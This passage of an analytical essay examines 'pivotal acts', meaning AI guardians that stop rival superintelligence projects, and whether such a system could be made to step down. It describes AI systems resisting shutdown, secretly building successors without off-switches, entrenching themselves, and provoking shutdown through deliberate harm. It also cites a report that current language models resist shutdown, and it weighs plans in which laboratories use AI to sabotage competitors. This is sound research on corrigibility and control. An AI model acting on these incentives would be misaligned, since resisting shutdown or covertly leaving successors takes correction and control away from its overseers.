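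Arbital acknowledges that the researchers might still fail. Commenters have objected, more basically, that a laboratory that can run human minds at high speed already has AI of more than human ability, since a simulated researcher is a kind of AI. Its competitors may then be close to something equally powerful. One commenter replied that a limited AI could design extremely fast computers for the simulations, but thought the neuroscience might be the harder part.

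Even if the plan worked, it would give the solution to fifty people rather than to humanity. With a lead of thousands of years, the fifty could probably prevent anyone else from catching up, so everyone else would depend on their goodwill. The plan assumes that the system that uploaded them is aligned, but we can't assume the same of the fifty, who would have ordinary human ambitions and a very long time to pursue them.

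One defender of the idea said he usually imagined the uploads using the time to build another AI, one that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought longer. In this version, a superintelligence still ends up in charge, but the single act gives people time to choose a better one.

Arbital also lists enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. This could benefit more people than uploading a small team, because any number might receive the treatment. But enhanced people would need time to use their abilities, and if the method worked only on embryos, they would have to grow up first. In the meantime, people would have to refrain from building rival superintelligences, or something would have to stop them.

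### Pressure from inside the project

The case for buying time assumes that the people who get it will use it patiently. Thomas Cederborg disputes this in *Shutting Down All Competing AI Projects Might Not Buy a Lot of Time*, using a scenario that grants his opponents almost everything. In it, a group of people has enhanced its own intelligence in successive generations, testing each new version of the method on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The group builds a limited AI that uploads its members, permanently removes all danger from outside projects, and keeps everyone calm and sane. It lets them launch a "sovereign" AI, one with authority to reshape the world, if a majority votes for it. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

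Then the newest generation notices that its treatment has changed its values. If the older members find out, they may take away the newest members' votes, and with them any say over how the sovereign AI works. So the newest members have a reason to get it launched before the others find out. They are also the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive, and they can truthfully warn that waiting is dangerous, because a later generation might hide a change in its values.

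The danger is that nobody has checked the sovereign AI's goals properly. Cederborg gives the example of a proposal to combine everyone's wishes through a kind of simulated parliament. It gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, and the most to those who wanted to do the most harm, but this flaw went unnoticed for years. He argues that skill at building a system that pursues a given goal is different from skill at finding flaws in the goal, so the enhanced group might have a great deal of the first and little of the second.

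His scenario is elaborate, and he admits that each added detail makes it less likely, but he also gives a simpler variant with ordinary voters. Suppose a launch needs a two-thirds majority, and 75% of voters support a particular goal, but their share shrinks by one percentage point a year. In a little over eight years they will lose the power to launch. Even without outside competitors, they face a deadline, and they may risk launching before they have finished examining the goal.

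A reader objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time is by definition not pivotal. Cederborg answered that his scenario closely matches Arbital's own example of uploading researchers, which seems right. Changing the label would not help the voters, but stricter rules might help them, such as a ban on any launch for a thousand years of the group's own time. Someone would then have to enforce the ban against the cleverest members. In Cederborg's scenario the limited AI, which is still running, does this, so the solution still depends on the AI.

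### Leaving a lock behind

In the same 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the chip example would be pivotal if the machines also prevented anyone from building a system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AI development "indefinitely pending an unlock", not just cause a brief and costly delay. The suspension would continue even if the superintelligence shut down.

Yudkowsky did not say who would decide when to unlock it. If the laboratory that built the AI decides, the laboratory takes over the position the superintelligence gave up, with power over every country on Earth. He acknowledged that machines able to find and destroy chips everywhere could probably destroy other things with little extra difficulty, or credibly threaten to.

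A government could hold the key instead. When a reader asked whether a major government would back the project, Yudkowsky replied that he could not see how anyone would realistically get into this position, even if alignment were solved. He found it easiest to imagine an emergency pact between the head of a leading laboratory and a small country such as Singapore. The reader doubted this, because any large power would be tempted to seize the AI and the team. Someone else suggested that Singapore would be a much less inviting target if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That may be true, but Singapore would then host the guardian, and everyone else would depend on Singapore's good behaviour.

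If nobody could change the mechanism or turn it off, people could never build a superintelligence, even if they learned to do it safely, and nobody could correct the mechanism if it began to destroy medical equipment by mistake. A concern like this seems to be behind Arbital's statement that preventing all hostile superintelligences would, in the nice case, be only temporary. Alternatively, the mechanism could turn itself off once people had solved alignment. But to judge whether they had, it would need to be advanced enough to evaluate the best AI research of its day.

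A simple lock with no keyholder has the advantage over a guardian that it would restrict people without dominating them. Domination, as Pettit describes it, requires a party that could interfere at will. A mountain range may stop people from going where they want, but it has no will, so it doesn't dominate them. Likewise, a mechanism that only ever did one thing, and that nobody could redirect, would take away people's freedom to build certain machines but wouldn't put them under anyone's power.

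It would have to stay that simple while clever people looked for ways round it, and commenters quickly found several. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs. Chip designers could study which features the machines looked for and design a chip without them. Many small computers could share a task over the internet. One commenter joked that a limit on computing power would need an exception for human brains, and another asked how the machines would recognize a computer.

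A fixed limit on computing power would eventually stop working as algorithms improved. Suppose it held every computer to a thousandth of the power a dangerous system needs. If that requirement fell by a factor of 3 a year, the limit would fail after a little over six years, and if it fell by a factor of 10, after three. Research would probably slow down without large computers to test ideas on, so the limit might last much longer. But at a factor of 3 a year, each further tenfold cut in permitted computing power would add only about two years, and it would take away more of the computing that people use for other things.

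A defender of the idea replied that the people behind the act might need to make further moves, and would be able to. But they would be able to only if their AI were still running. If an AI has to keep adjusting the lock, the lock is a guardian, or at least part of one. People could adjust the lock instead, with inspectors who understand new chips and algorithms and revise the rules. That might work, but then people would have taken over the task of stopping rivals, with the lock as one of their tools.

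### Planning to disable one's competitors

The proposals so far concern what happens after the act, but Critch thinks much of the harm comes before it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers a laboratory that plans to use its AI to shut down all other AI projects by force, through sabotage, hostile media campaigns or threats. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured this.

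He expects such a plan to go badly long before anyone carries it out. Other institutions will not want to cooperate with a group that is preparing to attack them. As the group grows and people come and go, an attitude of "us against the world" is hard to maintain, and members will begin to suspect one another of wanting to abandon the plan. In his follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that an executive who hires people willing to break into other companies has to wonder whether they will turn on him. If the group does obtain a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can respond, and may do something rash. Its competitors will hear of the plan from former employees. They will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

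Critch accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets many projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he doesn't think the first laboratory to succeed should therefore attack the others. He argues that well before a laboratory has an AI powerful enough to do that, it will have weaker ones whose abilities surprise people, and it can show these to neutral, influential outsiders who can help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI laboratories being the ones who plan to do it.

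Yudkowsky answered that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged Critch to first get the world to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Banning it should be much easier than controlling AI, since people already know what a plague is. Another critic made the same comparison, pointing out that governments had not banned such research despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. That critic conceded about a year later that he had been somewhat too pessimistic, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development, but he still did not expect a ban.

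The same critic complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. He thought a lone laboratory was many times more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch replied that his critic was still judging the act apart from the years of preparation leading up to it. Neither had much evidence. No laboratory has openly prepared such an act, and Critch presents the consequences as his own predictions.

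Others thought that companies already had many reasons to race and that the plan would add little. One commenter proposed a compromise in which nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but good people who happened to have an AI capable of one should use it. He argued that this would not speed up the race, because anyone who wanted to seize power would do so regardless. But he worried that a team might act before it was sure its AI was aligned.

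In a long reply to Critch's follow-up, another defender said that "safer" can mean either causing less harm yourself or reducing harm overall. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they made it less likely that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, he argued, a laboratory that refused to consider a pivotal act would be less likely to cause a disaster itself, but would perhaps make it more likely that someone else would cause one. He also wanted people to discuss such acts openly, because he thought a team that had never considered them was more likely to improvise one badly at the last minute.

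If the first superintelligence is already aligned, distrust and rashness within the team are much less of a worry, but fear among competitors is still a problem. One commenter noted that an aligned AI might decide on such an act by itself, whatever its makers had planned, because almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to prevent the end of the world. Other laboratories can work this out too. If they expect the first superintelligence to disable them, they have a strong reason to be first, even if no company ever announces a plan.

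Another commenter suggested that laboratories could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance that when one of them succeeded, the others would stop on request and the winner would treat them well in return. The first superintelligence would then need to act only against the few who had refused to sign or had broken their word. But the winner would have to keep its promise even after it no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

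### From acts to treaties

The people who made pivotal acts famous now mostly recommend halting AI development instead. MIRI describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building smarter-than-human AI safely, and its more recent work as raising the alarm. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. MIRI later said it expected to prioritize policy and communications over research. In 2025, according to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call his new book on the subject a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty that shut AI down, and that anything less would be a consolation prize.

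That November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published an example of such an agreement, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of research. MIRI was still promoting the draft in June 2026 as evidence that a global halt is possible. In May, it had again said that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

They changed their advice because they had lost hope of aligning an AI in time, even for a limited task. The defender who had imagined uploads building a better AI said he no longer thought alignment tractable enough for anyone to rely on AI to prevent extinction. He preferred international agreements, followed by work on enhancing human abilities. When another commenter said that less consensual options might be appropriate if and only if that approach failed, he asked how anyone would know it had failed before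 it was too late. These doubts about alignment don't apply if the first superintelligence is aligned. In that case, the problem with a single act is that its effects fade, come under someone's control, or need upkeep.

Some people still see a place for pivotal acts within a treaty. In a comment on *Unilateral pivotal acts, and government-backed governance efforts*, one reader suggests that powerful AI could supply the tools for a more reliable moratorium. Another replies that it is hard to imagine a US government agency agreeing internally to use tools that powerful. An aligned superintelligence might build those tools, hand them to the treaty's inspectors and then shut down, leaving the treaty's members with the power to lift the moratorium. A reader of *New Report*, the post that announced MIRI's draft treaty, answered the complaint that the draft had no exit plan by saying that it sets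 up an international body with authority to change the rules.

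## Could it be built to finish the task and stop?

After one large act, the superintelligence would still have to switch itself off or let people do it. A program that adds up a bill can stop when it has the total, because the total stays correct. But a world without rivals may not stay that way, so a system whose goal is such a world has a reason to keep running and maintain it.

Suppose the designers score the system only on whether the world goes 50 years without a dangerous rival. After finishing its task, the system correctly estimates that the chance of success is 0.60 if it shuts down, 0.94 if it shuts down but leaves a successor AI to do the same job, and 0.95 if it keeps running. These numbers are illustrative, but the system will keep running as long as that option has the highest chance of success.

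The designers could deduct 0.20 whenever the original system is still on. Staying is then worth 0.75 and leaving a successor is still worth 0.94, so the system builds a successor and shuts down, and people have a new guardian in place of the old one. The designers could instead deduct 0.40 for any guardian, original or successor. Staying is then worth 0.55, leaving a successor 0.54 and shutting down without one 0.60, so the system stops, with a 40% chance that a rival follows.

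The system stops only if the deduction is larger than the protection its presence adds, which here is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The more protection it adds, the larger the deduction must be to make it leave. With a deduction of 0.40, it would still leave if it expected the chance of success to fall from 0.95 to 0.56 after its departure, but it would stay if it expected the chance to fall to 0.50.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to distrust point deductions. An agent that loses points for deceiving people, but would still gain from misleading them, has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. Likewise, a system that loses points for leaving a successor might look for something that does a successor's work without meeting the definition, such as thousands of small programs that together watch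 for rivals. The paper recommends building a system that has no such incentive.

### Caring about a long future

How far ahead the system looks matters as much as the size of the deduction. If the risk is the same every year, a 0.60 chance of getting through 50 years means about a 0.99 chance of getting through one, and a 0.95 chance means about 0.999. A deduction of 0.01 would be enough to make a system leave if it cared only about the coming year, but one that cared about all 50 years would need a deduction of more than 0.35.

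In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) studies this conflict more generally. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when that means giving up other things they want. In the abstract of an earlier version, he adds that more patient agents will give up more to do so. A guardian has to be patient, because its job is to prevent something that may be decades away.

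*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that, under Thornley's conditions, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will choose to prevent shutdown. Even an aligned guardian would be such an agent if it correctly expected a rival to be built after it stepped back.

Others doubt that AI systems in general will resist shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a well-known mathematical argument that they tend to. It objects, among other things, that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from a result about most possible goals. That seems right, but the objection doesn't apply to the guardian, whose designers have given it a specific goal that it achieves better by staying on. A 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), reports that unfinished tasks cause some of today's leading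 language models to resist shutdown.

### Scoring only the finished act

The designers could score the system only at the moment it completes its act, instead of over the 50 years. If no other laboratory can build a superintelligence at that moment, the system gets full marks, and nothing later can change its score. It then has no reason to stay, but it also has no reason to choose an act that lasts. If disabling every project for a week is slightly easier than disabling them for ten years, it will disable them for a week.

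Even then, the system might not stop. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe a problem they call entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has, so it may keep raising the probability by counting them again, or by making a million more in case the first thousand were defective. Similarly, a system that had to disable every rival project could keep searching for one it had missed. A small deduction for continuing to run might fix this, because the system would stop once another search was worth less than the deduction. A small deduction is enough only because the system no longer cares what happens after it stops.

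Yudkowsky has long used a test that involves the same difficulty. An AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical in every cell though not in every molecule, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry this closely would take a very capable AI, and getting strawberries instead of something else would show that its designers could direct it. Stopping afterward would show that it either accepts correction or understands very well what people mean by doing nothing. Some alignment researchers think stopping is the unnatural part, because training a system to reach goals gives it habits of steering the world that persist after it reaches one goal.

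The strawberry test is easier than the guardian's task in one way, because the strawberries don't have to stay identical after the AI produces them. If the AI had to keep them identical for 50 years, it could not produce them and then do nothing else.

### A button it has no reason to guard

Designers could let people, rather than the system, decide when it should stop, and build it to go along with their decision. Soares and colleagues call an AI "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. A corrigible system lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs its safety measures when they break, or at least reports the fault, and it makes sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

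One way to get part of this goes back to Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A very intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if it were somehow indifferent to being blown up, it would have no reason to interfere.

Soares and colleagues work this out for an AI with a shutdown button. Suppose the AI gets a fixed reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the reward is less than it expects from carrying on, it will try to stop people from pressing. If the reward is more, it will try to get them to press, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. So the reward has to change with the AI's prospects. Call the AI's score for its normal work U_N, its score for shutting down properly U_S, and whatever it does before anyone presses the button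 a. When someone presses, the AI gets U_S plus an adjustment:

f(a) = E[U_N if nobody presses, given a] − E[U_S if someone presses, given a].

E stands for expected value. The first term gives the AI the value it would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. The guardian in the example now expects 0.95 whether or not someone presses the button.

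Once the button is pressed, this system would shut down even if it correctly predicted that a rival would follow. Its earlier actions have already fixed the adjustment, so it can now affect only U_S, which it raises by shutting down. But if nobody presses the button, the system guards people indefinitely.

Until someone presses the shutdown button, the system behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. A guardian like this would do nothing just to prepare people for its absence. For instance, it would not train inspectors to replace it unless they were also useful while it was running. The designers could define shutdown to include some months of training inspectors first, and the system would try to do that after the button was pressed, but it would not have prepared for it. Defining shutdown is difficult anyway. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do when it is halfway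 through constructing a building. Stopping every machine at once might injure people nearby, and taking the building down would keep parts of the AI running for days.

More strangely, the adjustment can give the AI a reason to have its own button pressed. Suppose a coin toss will earn the AI 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so that just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. If the AI builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected score without a press is then 10, and the adjustment gives the AI the same average score with a press. So the AI builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

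For a guardian, the bad luck would be that a rival was about to succeed. By the same reasoning, the guardian would gain from a device that switched it off whenever that happened, which is when people would need it most. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this problem, and some researchers think a known adjustment already fixes it.

### An AI that wants to be off

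Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. People get useful work from it by putting obstacles in its way and removing them in return for work, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe. If the AI learns to crack the lock, it switches itself off instead of attacking anyone. It is also less prone to entrenchment, because once it has shut down it cannot keep acting to make sure its goal has been met.

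Such a system would shut down even if a rival was about to follow, because it doesn't care about rivals. But it would probably shut down before doing any work, since a system that could stop every rival in the world could probably get past any obstacle meant to delay its shutdown. The authors are open to the possibility that no obstacle would hold a superintelligence. They accept that a highly capable AI may shut down immediately, and would treat this as a harmless failure from which its designers could learn.

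If an obstacle did hold, people would have to decide when the AI had earned its shutdown. They would have to judge soon after the act whether its effects would last, because watching for 50 years first would mean having a guardian for 50 years. The AI would gain as much by persuading them that the effects would last as by making them last. It might also try to frighten them into switching it off. In Goldstein and Robinson's example, an AI asked for cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead. They suggest answering misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power until it can no longer cause trouble. That might work on an AI that people can overpower, but a guardian has to be too strong for them to overpower.

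Keeping the system in reserve to restart in an emergency might not work, because an AI that wanted to be off permanently would have a reason to destroy its backup copies before shutting down. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it was off. Goldstein and Robinson also mention the more dangerous possibility that an AI might regard every similar system as part of itself and try to destroy the world to make sure they were all off.

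The paper calls its approach "beneficial goal misalignment" because the AI does useful things without sharing people's goals. A laboratory that chose it would give up the assumption that the first superintelligence shares people's goals, which is the reason to trust it.

### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, tries to make an agent care about its work without caring how long it gets to do it. His agents have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from its start until it shuts down.

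He uses "no preference" to mean only that the agent chooses at random between the two. Designers can train an agent to do this by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, in a setting where it can't remember its earlier choices. In another 2025 paper, Thornley and colleagues found that the method worked well on simple learning agents.

This lack of preference is much harder to change than ordinary indifference. Someone torn between pistachio and mint ice cream may still be torn after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, but will choose the pistachio if the shop adds something disgusting to it instead. Thornley's agent still has no preference between a long and a short trajectory however much better or worse one of them becomes.

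The agent wouldn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because in practice it never directly chooses how long it runs. Any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so all its options include the same possible lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between the lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice cream seller to fix the spin.

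In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip and has a 10% chance of running for a second period, when it would make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of making the other two. On average it makes 1.2 paperclips by allowing shutdown and 1.8 by resisting, so an ordinary maximiser resists. Thornley's agent instead compares the two choices separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none if it runs for one period, and three rather than two if it runs for two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it.

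Under "Neutrality+", a more developed version of the condition, the agent scores an action by adding up how well it does at each length, ignoring how likely each length is. This lets the agent invest. An action that earns one dollar in the first period and nothing in the second scores 1 + 1 = 2, because it earns a total of one dollar whether the agent runs for one period or two. An action that earns nothing in the first period and three dollars in the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses it.

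A guardian built this way would let people shut it down even when it correctly predicted a rival, because it would have no preference between a short run with a rival afterwards and a long run without one. Like the indifferent system, it would wait for people to shut it down, since it wouldn't give anything up to shorten its run. But it also wouldn't give anything up to lengthen its run, even if a rival or somebody else was trying to disable or destroy it. It would still work against a rival if that improved the results for every possible length of run. Designers could try to train it to defend itself against rivals and submit to people. It would then have to judge whether a shutdown attempt really came from people or from a rival, for instance when a rival had tricked people into giving the order. Thornley chose his condition because it is simple enough to avoid judgements like that.

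He offers POST as a third line of defence, in case an AI is neither fully aligned nor reliably averse to resisting shutdown. The first superintelligence in the dilemma is aligned by assumption, so its makers might also have made it averse to resisting shutdown. A doctor can want a patient to live and still respect a refusal of treatment. A superintelligence with the same attitude to humanity would care whether rivals were built, say honestly that it expected one, and switch itself off when people told it to. People could still find it hard to switch off, because its warning might change their minds, and it might know in advance which wording would do so. If they switched it off anyway, they would lose its protection.

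### Leaving a successor

All these designs restrain one system, but a second system can carry on the first one's work. The adjustment that makes an AI indifferent to its button also makes it indifferent to whether the things it builds will stop. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes software for heavy construction machinery. It could make the machines stop when someone presses its own button, but it would not do so if that hindered its normal work even slightly. Even if U_S includes a huge penalty for machines that keep running, the adjustment cancels the penalty in advance. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, that the AI should want to keep its switch working even when it is able to modify itself. Soares and colleagues could not say how much effort an AI should put into that. With no limit, it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking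 that it could still shut down.

Thornley's condition doesn't rule out successors either. Suppose the guardian's score counts what happens after it has gone, and it can prepare a successor that takes over if people switch it off. If people switch it off soon, the chance of no rival is 0.94 with the successor and 0.60 without. If they let it run for the full 50 years, the chance is 0.95 without a successor and perhaps 0.94 with one, because building it takes effort. Under Neutrality+, the guardian compares the sums of these chances, 1.88 with a successor and 1.55 without, so it builds one. It doesn't resist shutdown, but the successor ensures that shutdown makes little difference. If the score ignored everything after the guardian had gone, the guardian would have no reason to build a successor or leave people any other protection.

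Thornley replies that the easiest way for an AI to make a new agent is to copy itself, and the copies would accept shutdown too. To make an agent that resisted, the AI would have to train one and solve its own alignment problem, and people could watch for that more easily than for every possible form of resistance. Goldstein and Robinson similarly argue, about their own design, that an AI has as much reason as people do to fear that a new agent will have the wrong goals. These replies are less reassuring if the AI knows how to align another, and the first superintelligence may well know how, since its makers managed it.

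People also have to find the copies before they can shut them down. In a comment on *The shutdown problem*, an earlier online essay about Thornley's proposal, a reader imagines a paperclip-making AI that secretly builds a successor without a shutdown button. Thornley's agent has a reason for such secrecy that is unrelated to its own survival, even though building the successor openly would take less effort. People who know about the successor will fight it, which means fewer paperclips however long the original AI keeps running.

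### Running out of time

If people need not choose the moment of shutdown, designers can replace the button with a timer. They score the system only on results before a deadline, then subtract a penalty for every further moment it runs, large enough to outweigh anything it could have gained. With no button, nobody can be tricked into pressing it or talked out of pressing it. Such a system would shut down on time even if it knew that a rival would appear the next day, because results after the deadline don't count. It might still take extra precautions if it wasn't sure of the time, and it might build a successor without a deadline if that helped it before its own. Other agents that care about the distant future could also offer it benefits now in exchange for actions that take effect later.

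In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), the researcher known as davidad proposed a time limit for a whole protective system. AI services would help people build a scientific model of the world that people could understand, and other AI systems would search for a plan that provably kept certain disasters unlikely within that model. The system would hold off catastrophe while researchers worked on a more ambitious kind of alignment. davidad suggests that the founding coalition might limit the system's top-level policy to "some number of decades". The main system would assign most jobs to narrower systems with much shorter limits, which would leave less room for a long-lived successor. The proof would cover the main system's whole policy, but it is only as reliable as the model, and a superintelligence might find a possibility that the model left out.

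In March 2024 he added a note that this early draft was largely outdated and that his later programme, Safeguarded AI, had replaced it. The draft still shows how much people would have to decide even with a deadline. In setting the deadline, the coalition would have to weigh the harm of fixing some arrangements for decades against the time researchers needed for the harder alignment problem. If researchers had not solved it by the deadline, the system would shut down anyway, and people would have to choose between starting another and facing new rivals without one.

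## Could it guard for a limited time or with limited powers?

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system that would guard humanity for up to 200 years, a longer deadline than davidad's, and then give up control. He wanted to delay what he called the Singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, until people learned to bring it about safely. He admitted that the idea irritated him, because he loved freedom and wanted the Singularity at once, but he suspected it might be humanity's best option.

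### The AI Nanny

The Nanny would be "mildly superhuman", by which Goertzel means perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to online and offline surveillance systems worldwide. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and home automation.

Its makers would give it a fixed set of goals, with strong inhibitions against changing them or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would help to end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful things such as food, housing and computers. It would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its ability to do its work. It would avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who suggested that it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, it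 would have to cede control of the world.

But Goertzel's Nanny would cede control to "a more intelligent AI", not to people, whereas a real nanny leaves once the children can look after themselves. In his plan, people use the 200 years to work out what kind of superintelligence they want, and the Nanny makes way for it. Humanity therefore gets a stronger guardian, which then has to decide whether to step back.

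The handover would be difficult to arrange. A more intelligent AI is the clearest example of a technology that could threaten the Nanny's work, so the Nanny would have to let people study such systems while stopping them from switching one on too early. It might also have to judge whether a mind much more intelligent than its own was safe. Goertzel's wording of the goal requires the successor to be more intelligent but doesn't require it to be safe. He calls his list a simplified sketch, though, and would presumably add that requirement.

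Goertzel bases his case on five premises. The first is that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. The second and third are that, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources, and people become less able to monitor dangerous technology and prevent disasters. The fourth is that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a system with a high chance of launching a good Singularity. The fifth, which he calls a value judgement, is that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable. He calls the other four likely but uncertain.

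If the premises about damage and monitoring are right, the danger keeps growing while the Nanny holds it off. People who lost their guardian after 200 years would face cheaper and more destructive technology than people do today. That is a good reason to hand over to another guardian, but it also means that time alone doesn't bring people closer to managing without one.

In the best-known criticism of the Nanny proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the premise that a Nanny would be easier to build. They objected that making one safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making any superintelligence safe, according to *Nanny AI*, an online entry by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg. This objection matters less here, because the makers of an aligned superintelligence have already solved those problems. They might still prefer a Nanny because a guardian with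 a deadline and limited abilities might leave people freer.

### Corruption, misreading and "Oops"

Goertzel responds to the worry that power corrupts by arguing that this is a fact about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. He says an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to become greedy. That seems right, but a guardian could hold on to power without being greedy.

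He also discusses a paper by Steve Omohundro, which argues that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel considers its arguments mainly evolutionary, so they would apply to systems competing with others of similar strength, and the Nanny would have no equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, explain Omohundro's reasoning differently. They say that, whether or not a system has competitors, extra resources help with nearly any goal and the system is more likely to achieve its goal if it continues to exist. Either way, Goertzel's Nanny would try to keep its power for the 200 years, because one of the goals its makers give it is to stay smarter and more powerful than any human during that time.

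Goertzel has no complete answer to the worry that the Nanny might misread its goals. He points to its duty to listen when people say it has misunderstood, but concedes that it might misread that too. The duty also covers only errors of interpretation. If the Nanny understood its goals perfectly and the goals were bad, its inhibition against changing them would help keep them in place. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo it, and replies only "Oops." Elsewhere he recommends getting a feel for the system before giving it too much power, which would catch some flaws, but perhaps not those that appear only once it is in charge.

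### A date, a condition or a decision

The abstract of the journal version, Goertzel's *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), allows for a Nanny that either delays the Singularity or prevents it forever. Much the same machine could do either, so whether the guardian is temporary depends on how its makers arrange for its term to end. They could set a date, set a condition or leave the decision to people.

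A fixed end date requires no judgement when it arrives, but the founders have to choose it at the start, when they know least about how long people will need. Goertzel calls his 200 years somewhat arbitrary. If researchers learned how to build a safe successor after 20 years, people would have to wait another 180. He replies that they would be having a pretty good time, and that patience is a virtue. If nobody had learned how after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control. Someone would need the authority to order this, and if everyone expected the order, people would have little reason to treat the date as final. If nobody gave the order, builders of rivals would have known for 200 years exactly when they could start.

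Suppose the guardian leaves on schedule after a term without disasters, with no successor, and the danger returns at a constant yearly rate h. The chance of getting through the next T years is exp(−hT), as before. Over a century, that is about 37% if h is 1% and about 90% if h is 0.1%. Two hundred safe years would greatly benefit the people who lived in them, but, like the delay after a single act, they would improve the odds for later generations only if people used the time to lower h. A guardian with a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe would also have about an 18% chance of causing one within those 200 years.

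A condition for leaving can keep the guardian in place for as long as the danger lasts. For instance, the guardian might leave once people could hold the yearly risk below 0.1% without it. But someone has to judge when the condition is met. The guardian would probably be the best informed, but it would be judging whether to dismiss itself. A panel of people would be more independent, though it might depend on the guardian for most of its evidence.

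Repeating the test also makes an error more likely over time. Suppose a yearly panel has a 2% chance each year of wrongly finding that people are ready. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 64%. The panel could require several favourable findings in a row, which would make a mistaken exit much less likely but would delay a justified one. If the condition were so strict that the world never met it, the guardian would be permanent even though nobody had chosen that.

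If people decide whether to keep the guardian, those who bear the risk also judge it, and they can choose to accept the danger if it remains. Goertzel's rule against acts that a strong majority would oppose gives people some influence, but the Nanny would apply it by predicting their objections, and he doesn't mention any vote that could end the term early. The rule might even block the handover. If a strong majority feared the successor in year 200, the rule would conflict with the Nanny's goal of ceding control.

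People could also end the guardianship only if the guardian obeyed them, so they would need a system that accepts shutdown. They might dismiss the guardian too early because they resented it, or keep it too long, as people often do with temporary powers.

A compromise would be to end the guard on a fixed date unless people voted to renew it, perhaps for 20 years at a time. Alternatively, the guard could continue until people voted to end it, so that a deadlock would leave it in place. The choice depends partly on which mistake people could still correct. They could dismiss a guardian they had kept too long, if it were still willing to go, but they couldn't recover from extinction. This favours continuing by default while the danger is high, even though that default makes a permanent guardian more likely.

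### Asking what people would want

Seven years before Goertzel's essay, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were, and had matured together for longer. It would then act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In the sense that matters to Yudkowsky, the man wants box B.

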